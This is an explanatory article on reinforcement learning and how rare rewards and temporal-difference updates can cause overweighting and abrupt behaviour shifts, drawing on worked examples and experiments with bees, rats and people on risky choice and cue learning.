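# Reward Overweighting and Sudden Behaviour Shifts in Trained Agents

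## How a trained agent learns from a reward it did not expect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, without being shown correct answers to copy. After the program acts, it receives a number as its reward, and a learning rule makes actions that brought high numbers more likely. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon, Go and Atari games, and they now use it to train language models that write code. Psychologists and neuroscientists use much the same equations to describe how people and other animals learn from rewards such as food or money.

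In most of these methods, the size of an update depends on how far the reward differs from what the program predicted. An expected reward changes almost nothing, but an unexpected one can change a good deal, sometimes more than such a rare event deserves. Behaviour can also stay the same for thousands of updates and then shift within a handful. An overweighted reward sometimes causes a sudden shift, but either can happen without the other.

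### States, actions and values

The *agent* is the learner. At each moment it is in some *state*, a description of its situation, and it takes an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses a small grid with a cliff. The agent starts in one corner and moves one square at a time. The reward is −100 for walking off the cliff, +50 for reaching the goal, and −1 for every other step, so the agent gets a higher total reward if it reaches the goal in fewer steps.

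The *value* of a state is the total future reward the agent predicts from that state. The value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent predicts after taking that action. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. If γ = 1, rewards are not discounted.

A state's true value depends on the policy the agent follows. In Jensen's grid, the squares beside the cliff have high values under the best policy but low values under a random one, even close to the goal, because the agent keeps falling off. So when an agent changes its behaviour, the values it is trying to predict change too.

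### The prediction error

The agent has to estimate these values from experience. An older method is to wait for the final outcome and compare each prediction with it. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) proposed comparing each prediction with the next one instead. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. Temporal-difference (TD) learning raises the prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in, without waiting for Saturday.

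The rule in its simplest form needs two lines. If the agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the prediction error δ is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α·δ

where V is the agent's current estimate and α, the *step size*, is the fraction of the error by which one update changes the prediction. The first two terms of δ are the reward that came plus the discounted prediction from the new state. The last term is what the agent had predicted. Because the target includes one of the agent's own later predictions, the method goes by the name of *bootstrapping*. It amounts to learning a guess from a guess. For a fixed policy and a table of values it still gets to the right answer on average, provided the step size is small enough.

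The size of an update depends only on the error and the step size, so a freak event moves the estimate exactly as far as a typical event with the same error. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driver who leaves the highway expecting another 15 minutes to get home, gets stuck behind a slow truck, and takes 23. (The driver waits for the actual arrival time and does not bootstrap, but the step works in the same way.) The error is eight minutes, so a step size of one half raises the estimate by four. Sutton and Barto remark that this is probably too much, since the truck was probably bad luck.

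In principle, shrinking the step size over time stops an agent's estimates from fluctuating with recent outcomes, and the strongest convergence proofs assume it. With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating. In Sutton and Barto's five-state random walk, with a step size of 0.1, the estimates were about as good after 100 episodes as they ever became, and then they varied with the outcomes of the most recent episodes. Designers often accept this because the values an agent has to predict change as its policy changes, and an agent that barely updates can't keep up.

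### A reward of 10 at the end of a chain

In this example, an agent always moves from state A to B to C and then finishes. It collects a reward of 10 on leaving C and nothing before. All three state values start at 0, the step size is 0.1 and γ = 1.

On the first pass, the agent receives no reward and predicts none as it moves from A to B and from B to C, so the error is 0 at both steps. When it leaves C, it receives 10 where it had predicted 0, so the error is 10 and V(C) rises to 1. On the second pass, the step from B to C produces an error of 1 because V(C) is now 1 and V(B) is still 0, so V(B) rises to 0.1. The reward on leaving C is then 9 more than predicted, and V(C) rises to 1.9. V(A) stays at 0 until the third pass, when it rises to 0.01.

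| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Error on leaving C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 2.71 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.64 | 6.51 | 3.87 |
| 50 | 8.88 | 9.66 | 9.95 | 0.06 |

Over repeated passes, the prediction error moves back to earlier states. At first, only leaving C produces an error. By pass 11, the error on leaving B (3.87) is larger than the error on leaving C (3.49), and by pass 21, the error on leaving A is the largest of the three. Jensen shows the same backward movement along the path to the goal in the cliff grid.

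The reward was 10 on every pass, but it raised V(C) by a full point on the first pass and by less than a hundredth of a point on the fiftieth. If the reward failed to appear on pass 51, the error would be −9.95 and V(C) would drop by about a point. Once the agent predicts a reward accurately, a missing reward therefore changes V(C) about as much as the first reward did.

Psychologists have their own version of this rule, for single trials. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner described an animal that sees one or more cues, say a tone and a light, followed by a reward r. Each cue present on the trial changes by

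ΔV(cue) = α·(r − V(total))

where V(total) is the sum of the values of all the cues present and α can differ from cue to cue. There is no next state inside a trial, so the term γV(s′) drops out. The shared error is the important part. If the tone alone already predicts the full reward and an experimenter adds a light, the error is zero and the light gains nothing, even though it comes before the reward every time. Animals do behave this way, an effect known as *blocking*, and Rescorla and Wagner built the rule mainly to explain it. If training on the tone had stopped at 6 out of 10, the error would be 4, and with a step size of 0.1 both cues would gain 0.4. All this supposes that the values of separate cues add up, which some combinations of cues violate.

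Recordings made in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in the 1980s and early 1990s revealed a biological counterpart to the prediction error in dopamine-producing neurons. The neurons fired in bursts at unpredicted rewards, the bursts moved to earlier cues as the animal learned, and firing dipped when an expected reward failed to come. Sutton and Barto report that most, though not all, of the recorded neurons fitted this pattern. Jensen notes that later experiments have challenged this simple account, and that newer theories propose that dopamine signals errors about things besides value, such as salience and movement.

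### From predictions to behaviour

An agent's policy turns its predicted values into actions, and some policies respond far more than others to small changes in those values. A *greedy* policy always takes the action with the highest predicted value. If one action has a predicted value of 5.00 and another has 4.99, a greedy agent always takes the first. If the second value rises by 0.02, the agent always takes the second action instead. The shift is nearly as large for an agent that acts at random in a small fraction of cases and greedily in the rest.

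A *softmax* policy gives each action a score, or *logit*, and sets

π(a|s) = exp(logit of a) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all actions

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Using 5.00 and 4.99 as the logits, the same nudge of 0.02 moves the second action from 49.75% to 50.25%. The smoothness has limits, though. Designers can multiply all the scores by a constant before applying the formula, and with a constant of 100 the nudge moves the second action from 27% to 73%.

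Sutton and Barto give an example in which a greedy agent's sudden switch between actions can greatly lower its score. The agent walks a corridor of three states and receives a reward of −1 per step. Left and right are swapped in the middle state, and the agent can't tell the states apart. If it acts greedily 90% of the time and at random otherwise, it can either go mostly right, which scores a little under −44, or mostly left, which scores a little under −82. A tiny change in its value estimates for the two actions can switch it from one policy to the other. An agent that could go right with any probability would do best at about 59%, scoring about −11.6.

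Many modern systems skip the step from values to actions and adjust the policy directly. A *policy gradient* method raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers that of actions that did worse. After taking action a in state s it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · advantage · ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor, the gradient of the action's log-probability, has one number for each parameter and gives the direction in which the action becomes more likely fastest. The *advantage* scales the step in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. It is the total reward that followed the action minus a baseline, commonly the predicted value of the state. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged and can make learning much faster, because it removes noise caused by some states being good whatever the agent does. Some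 methods use the TD error itself as the advantage, and some methods for language models take the baseline from other answers to the same prompt.

The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so a rarely chosen action gets a stronger push each time the agent does choose it. Sutton and Barto explain that without the division, common actions would have an advantage simply because the agent chooses them more often. The correction is fair when averaged over many samples, but not for a single sample.

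Suppose a softmax policy has two actions, one with a probability of 1% and the other 99%, and one adjustable logit for each. The policy chooses the rare action, which has an advantage of 10, and the step size is 0.1. The rare action's logit rises by 0.99 and the other falls by 0.99, which raises the rare action's probability from 1% to 6.8%. If the policy had chosen the common action with the same advantage, each logit would have moved by only 0.01. Suppose the policy then chooses the rare action three more times, each with an advantage of 10, and the common action earns exactly its baseline in between, so it causes no change. The rare action's probability rises to 32%, then 65%, then 79%.

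### Tables, weighted sums and networks

So far each state has had its own entry in a table, and updating one entry has not changed the others. A table is impractical when there are too many states to list, so the agent instead computes its predictions from a smaller set of adjustable weights. Changing one weight then changes the predictions for many states at once.

A *linear value function* describes each state by a fixed list of features, x₁, x₂ and so on, and predicts the weighted sum

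V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

The TD update changes each weight by α·δ times the corresponding feature. Suppose state s has features (1, 1), another state u has features (1, 0), the step size α is 0.1 and the error δ at s is 10. Both weights rise by 1, so the prediction for s rises by 2 and the prediction for u rises by 1, even though the agent did not visit u. For any pair of states, an error at one changes the prediction for the other by α·δ times the sum of the products of their features. This is exact for any step size. The Rescorla–Wagner rule uses a linear value function whose features are 1 for present cues and 0 for absent ones.

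A deep network passes its input through many layers of weights and applies a nonlinear function at each layer. The update has the same form, except that the gradient of the prediction replaces the features. But this gradient depends on the weights, so it changes whenever an update changes them. The dot product of the two states' gradients is therefore a good forecast of the spillover only for small steps.

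Agents use weights because spillover lets them make sensible predictions in states they have never visited. But spillover can also make estimates in other states worse, which later cases treat as *interference* between states. Sutton and Barto point out that when there are far fewer weights than states, making one estimate more accurate invariably makes others less accurate. They also observe that almost all the useful convergence results are for linear or simpler functions. This is a large part of why people reason about networks as if they were linear.

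### Overweighting and abrupt shifts

*Overweighting* happens when an outcome influences a prediction or a policy more than its probability times its size justifies. An option that gives a reward of 10 once in a hundred tries, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.1 per try on average. Suppose an agent with a step size of 0.1 has estimated this value correctly. When the reward comes, the estimate jumps to 1.09, about eleven times the true value. The estimate then falls by a tenth with each unrewarded try, so it takes 23 of them to return to about 0.1.

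Over a long enough run, the agent's estimate is correct on average, so looking only at averages would not reveal the overweighting. It occurs only in the period after a payout, and it does harm only if the agent acts on the inflated estimate during that period, or stops trying the option and so never collects the evidence that would lower it.

An *abrupt shift* is a change in behaviour over a few updates that is large compared with the change over the many updates before it. The same change can look abrupt on one measure and gradual on another, so the comparison needs a fixed measure. In the two-action example, the probability of the rare action rose by 6, 25, 33 and then 14 percentage points over four updates, while the gap between the two logits closed by 2.0, 1.9, 1.4 and 0.7. A plot of the probabilities would show a sudden rise even though the logit gap was closing more slowly with each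 update.

Overweighting and sudden shifts can each occur without the other. If the agent with the one-in-a-hundred option also has a safe option that always gives a reward of 2, the rare reward inflates its estimate of the risky option to 1.09. That is still below 2, so a greedy agent keeps choosing the safe option, and its behaviour doesn't shift despite the overweighting. A shift can also occur without overweighting, as when one action has a steady value of 5 and the estimate for another climbs from 4 to 5.01 over thousands of small, accurate updates. A greedy agent abandons the first action completely once the second estimate passes 5, although it has not overweighted any single reward.

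### Three linear assumptions

People who try to foresee what a trained agent will do tend to lean on straight lines, and they draw them in different places.

One assumption is that the agent has learned values that are weighted sums of features. If it holds, the agent's prediction for a new combination of cues follows from its predictions for the individual cues. The Rescorla–Wagner rule and all linear value functions satisfy this assumption by construction, but a neural network can learn that two cues together mean something neither means alone.

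The current gradient predicts the side effects of a single update exactly when the value function is linear, but not always when the policy is a softmax, even in the smallest case. When the rare action above had its first success, the gradient implied that the common action's probability would fall from 99% to 97.0%, but it fell to 93.2%. Bootstrapping adds a complication because changing the weights moves the next update's target as well as the prediction, and TD methods ignore the change in the target when they compute their step.

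The last assumption is that behaviour will keep changing at its recent rate, and it is probably the one people most often make without noticing. It can fail even when the value function is linear. If the policy is greedy, the other two assumptions can hold exactly for the value function's predictions while the agent's choices flip between one update and the next. Softmax policies change more gradually, but still not in a straight line. After the rare action's first success, linear extrapolation puts its probability after the second at 13%, but it rises to 32%. After the third success, extrapolation gives 97% for the fourth, but the probability reaches only 79%.

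## One large payout in a simple choice task

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A always pays 1. Option B pays 100 with a probability of 0.005 and otherwise nothing, so it pays 0.5 per choice on average, half as much as A. The agent keeps an estimate of each option's reward. After each choice, it changes the chosen option's estimate by the step size, 0.1, times the prediction error, which here is the reward minus the estimate. It picks the option with the higher estimate 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise, so it tries the lower-rated option on 5% of its choices.

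The estimate for A soon settles at 1. The estimate for B starts at 0 and stays there until B first pays. This takes about 4,000 choices on average, because the agent tries B once in twenty choices and B pays once in two hundred tries. The payout raises B's estimate from 0 to 10, twenty times B's true mean. In one update, the agent goes from choosing B 5% of the time to choosing it 95% of the time.

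Each unrewarded choice of B cuts the estimate by a tenth, and after 22 of them it is 0.985. The agent then switches back to A as suddenly as it switched to B. It loses about half a point per choice of B, or 11 points in all. That is a small loss for an event that happens about once in 4,000 choices, even though the agent's behaviour changes almost completely while it lasts.

### How much one outcome counts

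Rearranging the update rule, with V as the estimate for B, shows where the factor of twenty comes from:

new V = V + α(r − V) = (1 − α)V + αr

The newest reward gets a weight of α, and the old estimate keeps a weight of 1 − α. The next update multiplies every earlier weight by 1 − α again. A reward from k choices ago, counting the newest as k = 0, therefore has a weight of

α(1 − α)^k

The true mean weights each outcome by its probability p. When the step size α is larger than p, the agent therefore overweights an outcome it has just seen by a factor of α/p. Here that factor is 0.1/0.005, or 20, and it shrinks with each unrewarded choice of B after the payout.

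| Unrewarded choices since the payout | Weight of the payout | Estimate for B | Weight ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 3.5 | 7 |
| 22 | 0.98% | 0.98 | 2 |
| 29 | 0.47% | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.1 |

After 29 unrewarded choices, the agent underweights the payout, and payouts are typically much further apart than that. An agent that chose B every time would overestimate its value about 14% of the time and underestimate it the other 86%. These errors cancel on average, so whether a constant step size overweights or underweights a rare reward depends on when the estimate is measured.

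The step size can also shrink. If the agent uses 1/n on its nth choice of an option, its estimate is the plain average of all the option's outcomes so far, regardless of their order. A first payout on the 200th choice of B then raises the estimate to exactly 0.5. But 1/n is larger than 0.005 on every earlier choice, so an early payout still gets too much weight. If B first pays on the tenth choice, the estimate rises to 10, just as it did with the constant step size, but it then takes 91 further unrewarded choices to fall below 1, instead of 22. A constant step size of 0.001 would never overweight a single payout of B, but the agent would need thousands of tries to get close to the true mean.

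### When the risky option is the better one

If the payout probability rises to 0.02 and everything else stays the same, B yields an average of 2 per choice, twice as much as A, so the agent would do best to choose B every time.

Suppose the agent's estimate for B is exactly right, at 2. Seven unrewarded choices are enough to lower it to 0.96, and there is an 87% chance that the next seven choices all pay nothing. Even if B has just paid and its estimate is 10, there is a 64% chance that the next 22 choices all pay nothing and the agent drops B.

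Once it does, the estimate stays just below 1, because the agent has stopped collecting the outcomes that would correct it. A purely greedy agent would never choose B again, but this one still tries B on 5% of its choices. At that rate, the next payout is about 1,000 choices away, and the unrewarded tries in between lower the estimate further. In the long run, the agent chooses B about 8% of the time and earns about 1.08 per choice. With correct estimates and the same amount of random exploration, it would earn 1.95.

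Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. They argue that any process that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. An agent that overestimates B keeps choosing it and discovers the error, but one that underestimates B stops choosing it and so doesn't find out that it was wrong. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the argument to learners that, like this agent, sample an option less when they think it inferior but don't avoid it completely.

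The agent therefore loses about 870 points to underweighting in every 1,000 choices, far more than the roughly 11 points it lost to overweighting over 4,000 choices in the first task.

Denrell and March also found that slower adaptation weakens the bias. With a step size of 0.01 and a correct estimate of 2, the agent would need 69 unrewarded choices in a row to drop B. The chance that the next 69 all go unrewarded is 25%, compared with 87% for the seven it needed before. But they point out that a slow learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

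### Risk aversion without a utility curve

Economists usually explain risk aversion with a curved utility function, in which each extra unit of reward adds less satisfaction than the one before. An agent with this function prefers a sure 2 to a one-in-three chance of 6, even though both average 2. The hot stove effect can produce the same preference in an agent that values 6 exactly three times as much as 2.

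Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, made this argument using simulated bumblebees. They started from an experiment by the biologist Leslie Real, in which every blue artificial flower held 2 µl of sugar solution, a third of the yellow ones held 6 µl, and the other yellow ones held none. The bees in Real's experiment made about 85% of their visits to the blue flowers.

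Niv and colleagues evolved a learning rule instead of choosing one by hand. Each simulated bee had a small neural network and 28 genes, which set the network's wiring, its starting weights and how those weights changed with experience. The bee made 100 flights over a field with two types of flower. One type always held 0.7 µl of nectar, and the other held 1 µl a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. The two types swapped contents at a random point in the second or third quarter of the bee's life, so a bee had to learn and relearn quickly to do well. The simulation ran for 500 generations of 100 bees, and bees that gathered more nectar were more likely to become parents.

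Five of the ten evolutionary runs produced bees whose choices depended on reward. When Niv and colleagues tested those bees in a new environment, the bees avoided risk, although their reward signal was simply the amount of nectar. Bees that had evolved in a world without risk showed the same preference.

In an exaggerated version of Real's task, an agent has a step size of 1, so its estimate for each colour is whatever it last found there, and it chooses a colour at random on one visit in ten. After finding a yellow flower empty, the agent prefers blue until a random visit to yellow finds 6 µl. It makes about 93% of its visits to blue flowers. The simulations and this example show that risk aversion doesn't require a curved utility function, though real bees may have one as well.

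### People who sample before they choose

According to prospect theory, an influential account of risky choice, people who read a description of a gamble choose as if its rare outcomes were more likely than they are. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found that people who learned the odds by sampling chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are.

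They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa and gave each of them three of six choice problems. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could click each one as often as they liked, with every click showing one randomly drawn outcome. The clicks were free practice, and only the final choice counted for money. These are four of the six problems:

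| Risky option | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose the risky option after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with probability 0.1 | 3 for sure | 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 32 with probability 0.025 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 32 | 64% | 12% |
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 3 for sure | 0 | 36% | 88% |
| −32 with probability 0.1 | −3 for sure | −32 | 36% | 72% |

Students who had sampled were less drawn to rare prizes and less deterred by rare disappointments. The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems, and five of the six differences were statistically significant.

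The main reason was small samples. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. In the first problem in the table, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. A small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times and an outcome has a probability of 0.1, they will see it twice on average, but about 392 people will see it less often than that and only about 323 will see it more often. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was a prize, those students chose the option with the prize 23% of the time, compared with 58% for students who had seen it at least as often as expected.

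Later draws also influenced choices more than earlier ones. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws from each button into an earlier and a later half and predicted the final choice from the average payoffs in one half. Predictions were correct for 59% of choices using the earlier half and 75% using the later half. A constant step size would produce this recency effect, and it would make people underweight rare events even in large samples, since the last few draws seldom include one.

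The hot stove effect probably explains little of this, because bad draws cost the students nothing and they sampled the two buttons about equally. Researchers have disputed whether the students misjudged anything. A student who never saw the 32 could have weighed every draw correctly and still turned the gamble down. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) trace this objection to Fox and Hadar, who attributed the gap to sampling error. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting. The recency result also suggests this, because a student's earlier and later draws came from the same sample.

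### Surprise, step size and appetite for risk

So far, the agent's step size has not depended on how surprising a reward was, but people's step size seems to. In *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory*, participants repeatedly stated how much they expected a category of picture to be worth, so the experimenters could calculate the step size directly by dividing each change in a participant's prediction by the preceding prediction error. In both experiments, larger errors in either direction went with larger step sizes.

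Rare rewards are usually surprising, so an agent that takes larger steps after surprises would overweight them even more. If the payout of 100 briefly raised the agent's step size from 0.1 to 0.3, the estimate for B would jump to 30 and the agent would need 33 unrewarded choices to go back to A. A larger step makes sense if the surprise means that the world has changed, but it does harm if the surprise is only noise.

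Koch, Zika and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults*, tested people in a task where large surprises were only noise, because each option's payout distribution stayed the same throughout a run. The 102 participants, half aged 19 to 30 and half aged 50 to 73, learned about three options. The middle option usually paid about 7 points more than its own average, but a fifth of the time it paid about 28 points less, which put it below the worst option's average. On a fifth of the trials, the experimenters told participants which option to take so that they kept sampling all three. Participants tended to reverse their choice right after a large surprise, older adults more so than younger ones. A model in which surprise changed the step size fitted the choices best, though people varied a great deal in how they seemed to learn.

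People can also take more risk when the options on offer are better than they expected, but this evidence doesn't extend to surprise at the outcome of their last choice. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, analysed 27 people who each made 480 choices between pairs of images. In each set of four images, two paid 60 points on average and two paid 40. At each average, one image's payouts varied widely (standard deviation 20) and the other's varied little (standard deviation 5).

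The average across all four images was 50, so the appearance of two 60-point images was good news before the participant had chosen anything. In those trials people preferred the more variable image, and when two 40-point images appeared they preferred the steadier one. The difference was about 12 percentage points. Moeller and colleagues explain it with a model that scores each image as

score = V + tanh(ωδ) × S

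where V is the image's learned value, S is the learned spread of its payouts, δ is the prediction error when the images appear and ω sets how strongly that error matters. The function tanh is positive for good news and negative for bad, so spread counts in an image's favour after good news and against it after bad news. No estimate of an image's average payout has to be wrong.

Moeller and colleagues also tested whether people took more risk after a choice paid better than expected, and found no evidence that they did. The earlier outcome came about 3.5 seconds before the next choice, while the images appeared only one second before, so a short-lived effect of the outcome could have faded. A model with separate step sizes for good and bad surprises fitted the data as a whole slightly better than theirs, although it failed to reproduce the difference in risk-taking.

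### Rats and the 80-pellet jackpot

None of these human experiments used a reward as rare as B's original payout. *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* (Degoulet, Willem and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2026) came closer, with 20 rats. Each rat could poke its nose into any of four holes, over 41 sessions of about 120 pokes. One hole could deliver a jackpot of 80 sugar pellets, one could lock the rat out for 240 seconds, one could do either, and one could do neither. Each extreme outcome had a planned probability below 1%. Holes with a possible jackpot gave smaller rewards the rest of the time, and holes without the 240-second lockout had longer ordinary lockouts.

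Thirteen of the rats avoided the long lockout almost completely but went for the jackpot only part of the time. Degoulet and colleagues then compared the ten pokes before each extreme outcome with the ten after it. Jackpots made almost no difference. After a long lockout, most rats moved slightly further towards the holes that couldn't cause one. The rats showed no sign of rushing to the hole that had just delivered 80 pellets, as an agent with a large constant step size would have.

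A standard learning model with separate step sizes for gains and losses could not reproduce the rats' choices. For 17 of the 20 rats, the best model added a separate bonus or penalty to any hole that could produce an extreme outcome. Degoulet and colleagues conclude that rats treat rare, extreme outcomes differently from common ones.

The journal eLife published the study with its reviews, and the editors rated the evidence for that conclusion as incomplete. The second reviewer of *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* objected that the design never isolates the rare event. Each hole that could deliver 80 pellets also delivered other large but less rare rewards, such as 12 pellets, and its rewards varied more overall. A rat that responded only to the 12-pellet rewards, or only to the variability, could have made the same choices. The model's bonus doesn't rule out these explanations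 because, as the reviewer understood it, the bonus depends on whether a hole *could* give a jackpot, not on whether the rat ever received one.

The reviewer also pointed out that most rats made the great majority of their pokes in two holes, and that the experimenters had assigned those options to the rats' two favourite holes from training. Extreme outcomes could come only on the 10th or 60th poke of a session, so they weren't random. Degoulet and colleagues reply that rats that had learned this timing would have changed holes around those pokes, and that they never saw this.

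The ten-poke comparison may have missed an effect of the jackpots. According to the reviewer, people often avoid an option briefly after it gives a rare reward and then choose it more often a little later, and an average over ten choices could hide both. The comparison also pools pokes at the hole that gave the jackpot with pokes at the other hole that could have given one.

Four of the rats experienced the long lockout only once in the experiment. The reviewer suggests that one early unlucky outcome could have made some rats avoid a hole permanently. This hot stove effect would look like extreme sensitivity to rare losses, even in a rat that learned from them in the ordinary way.

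## Cues whose rewards do not add up

The agent in the two-option task kept a separate estimate for each option and never had to combine them. Most situations contain several cues at once, and a linear value function adds up the reward each cue predicts alone. This sum can be badly wrong, as when two drugs each relieve a headache but make the patient ill if taken together.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule also adds cues' predictions in this way. Psychologists have tested it for half a century, so they have good evidence of where adding matches what animals and people learn and where it doesn't. Temporal-difference learning has a separate problem, which is that its estimates can grow without limit even when a weighted sum could predict every reward exactly.

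### What adding explains

In 1969 Leon Kamin reported the best-known demonstration of blocking. Rats first learned that one cue, A, signalled a shock. Then A and a second cue, B, appeared together before the same shock. These rats learned less about B than a control group that had only encountered the two cues together.

If the shock counts as an outcome of size 1, A already predicts all of it, so B stays at 0. In the control group, both cues start at 0 and are updated by the same errors, so each ends at 0.5 if their step sizes are equal. In a table with a separate estimate for each cue, B's estimate would instead climb from 0 to 1, whatever the rat already knew about A.

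The shared error also implies, less obviously, that an animal can come to expect less from a cue that has never appeared without the full reward. Suppose an animal learns about A and B on separate trials until each predicts a reward of 1, and the experimenter then presents them together, still with a reward of 1. The pair predicts 2, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, each cue's prediction drops to 0.9 after one trial and to about 0.55 after ten, approaching 0.5. The animal should therefore expect less from A alone than it did before the pairing.

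Psychologists call this the *overexpectation effect*, and animals usually show it. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) write that animals typically respond more weakly to a cue after the joint training than control animals that skipped it, though they note a conflicting study from 1974. Researchers have found blocking and overexpectation in species from honeybees to humans, but other experiments have reliably failed to find this competition between cues.

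The rule fits overexpectation because the animals seem to add the two cues' predictions even though the pair brings no more reward than either cue alone. A reward of 1 follows A alone, B alone and the pair, and no two weights can predict all three. If the three kinds of trial alternate, the least-squares fit (the one with the smallest average squared error) gives each cue a weight of 2/3, which predicts too little for each cue alone and too much for the pair (4/3).

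### A pair that pays nothing

In *negative patterning*, a reward of 1 follows A alone and B alone, but nothing follows the two together. Both weights have to be positive to predict the separate rewards, and then the pair's prediction must be larger than either. With equal numbers of each kind of trial and a weight of w for each cue, the squared errors add up to

2(1 − w)² + (2w)²

The squared error is smallest at w = 1/3. The agent then predicts 1/3 for each cue alone and 2/3 for the pair, so it expects the most reward from the only combination that is never rewarded. More training doesn't help, because a trial with A raises A's weight as much as a trial with the pair lowers it. Showing the pair more often shrinks all the predictions, but the prediction for the pair stays twice as large as the prediction for each cue.

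A constant term, which is a weight that counts on every trial, solves the problem only if every trial has a cue. In an animal experiment, the constant can stand for the background, such as the cage. With a constant of 2 and a weight of −1 for each cue, the agent predicts all three outcomes correctly, but it predicts a reward of 2 when neither cue is present. A real animal spends much of its time in the cage with neither cue and no reward. Adding these blank trials turns the task into *exclusive-or*, in which the reward comes only if exactly one of the two cues is present. The best linear fit then gives both cues a weight of 0 and predicts a reward of 0.5 on every trial.

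| Trial | Reward | Prediction with no constant | With a constant, no blank trials | With a constant and blank trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Dawson (2008) argues in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning* that a simulation of negative patterning must include blank trials if negative patterning is meant to be exclusive-or. He points to a published study that compared neural networks with animals but left out blank trials. The networks may have been learning a different task from the animals, which could explain some of the differences between them.

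An agent at the best fit for exclusive-or still has an error of plus or minus 0.5 on every trial, so its weights never settle if the step size is constant. With a step size of 0.1, one rewarded trial with A raises the predictions for both A and the pair from 0.5 to 0.6. This happens even though the reward was neither rare nor unusually large, because the agent cannot raise its prediction for A without also raising the one for the pair.

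Rats, pigeons, rabbits and people all eventually learn negative patterning, so they can't be relying only on a sum of fixed weights for the separate cues. Early in training, though, people can respond as if they were. In two experiments, participants learned a negative-patterning task alongside the reverse task, *positive patterning*, in which an outcome followed two other cues only when they appeared together. The experiments used goal-tracking, which measures how strongly someone expects an outcome by recording responses directed at the place where it will arrive. During the first half of training, participants responded more strongly to the unrewarded pair than to either of its rewarded cues.

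They also found positive patterning easier. A weighted sum can at least rank its trials correctly, because the best linear fit, with a constant and blank trials included, predicts 0.75 for the rewarded pair and 0.25 for each unrewarded cue. Rival theories also predict this advantage, so the strong early response to the unrewarded pair is more informative. The experimenters interpreted that response cautiously, arguing that a model can reproduce it whether or not the model treats cues as separate elements, as long as each cue contributes as much in a pair as it does alone.

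### Repairing the sum

The oldest solution keeps the sum but adds a term for an extra cue, X. It assumes that the learner perceives X whenever A and B appear together, and that X is specific to the combination. George (2018), in *Stimulus similarity affects patterning discrimination learning*, gives the final weights for a reward of 1 as 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for X. A or B alone then predicts 1, and the pair predicts 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

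The extra cue takes time to gain its negative weight. The table below shows the rule applied with all weights starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1. Each round has one trial of A, one of B and one of the pair, and all three updates take effect at the end of the round.

| After round | Prediction for A or B | Weight of X | Prediction for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.32 | −0.18 | 0.46 |
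| 12 | 0.43 | −0.45 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.80 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.95 | −1.86 | 0.04 |

The prediction for the pair at first rises faster than the predictions for the separate cues, but it peaks after about six rounds and falls below them after twelve. This resembles the goal-tracking results. Someone who watched only the first few rounds would conclude that the agent was learning to expect more reward from the pair than from either cue alone.

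The value function is still linear, since X is another feature with its own weight. So whether rewards "add up" depends on which features the agent has. Giving each combination its own feature is a problem because there are so many combinations. Ten cues have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty have more than a million.

In John Pearce's *configural theory*, the learner stores each whole pattern of cues as a unit with its own weight, instead of adding up the weights of separate cues. A new pattern partly activates the units for similar patterns. The similarity of two patterns is the share of the first pattern's cues that also appear in the second, multiplied by the share of the second's cues that also appear in the first. For cue A alone and a pair that includes A, the similarity is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5.

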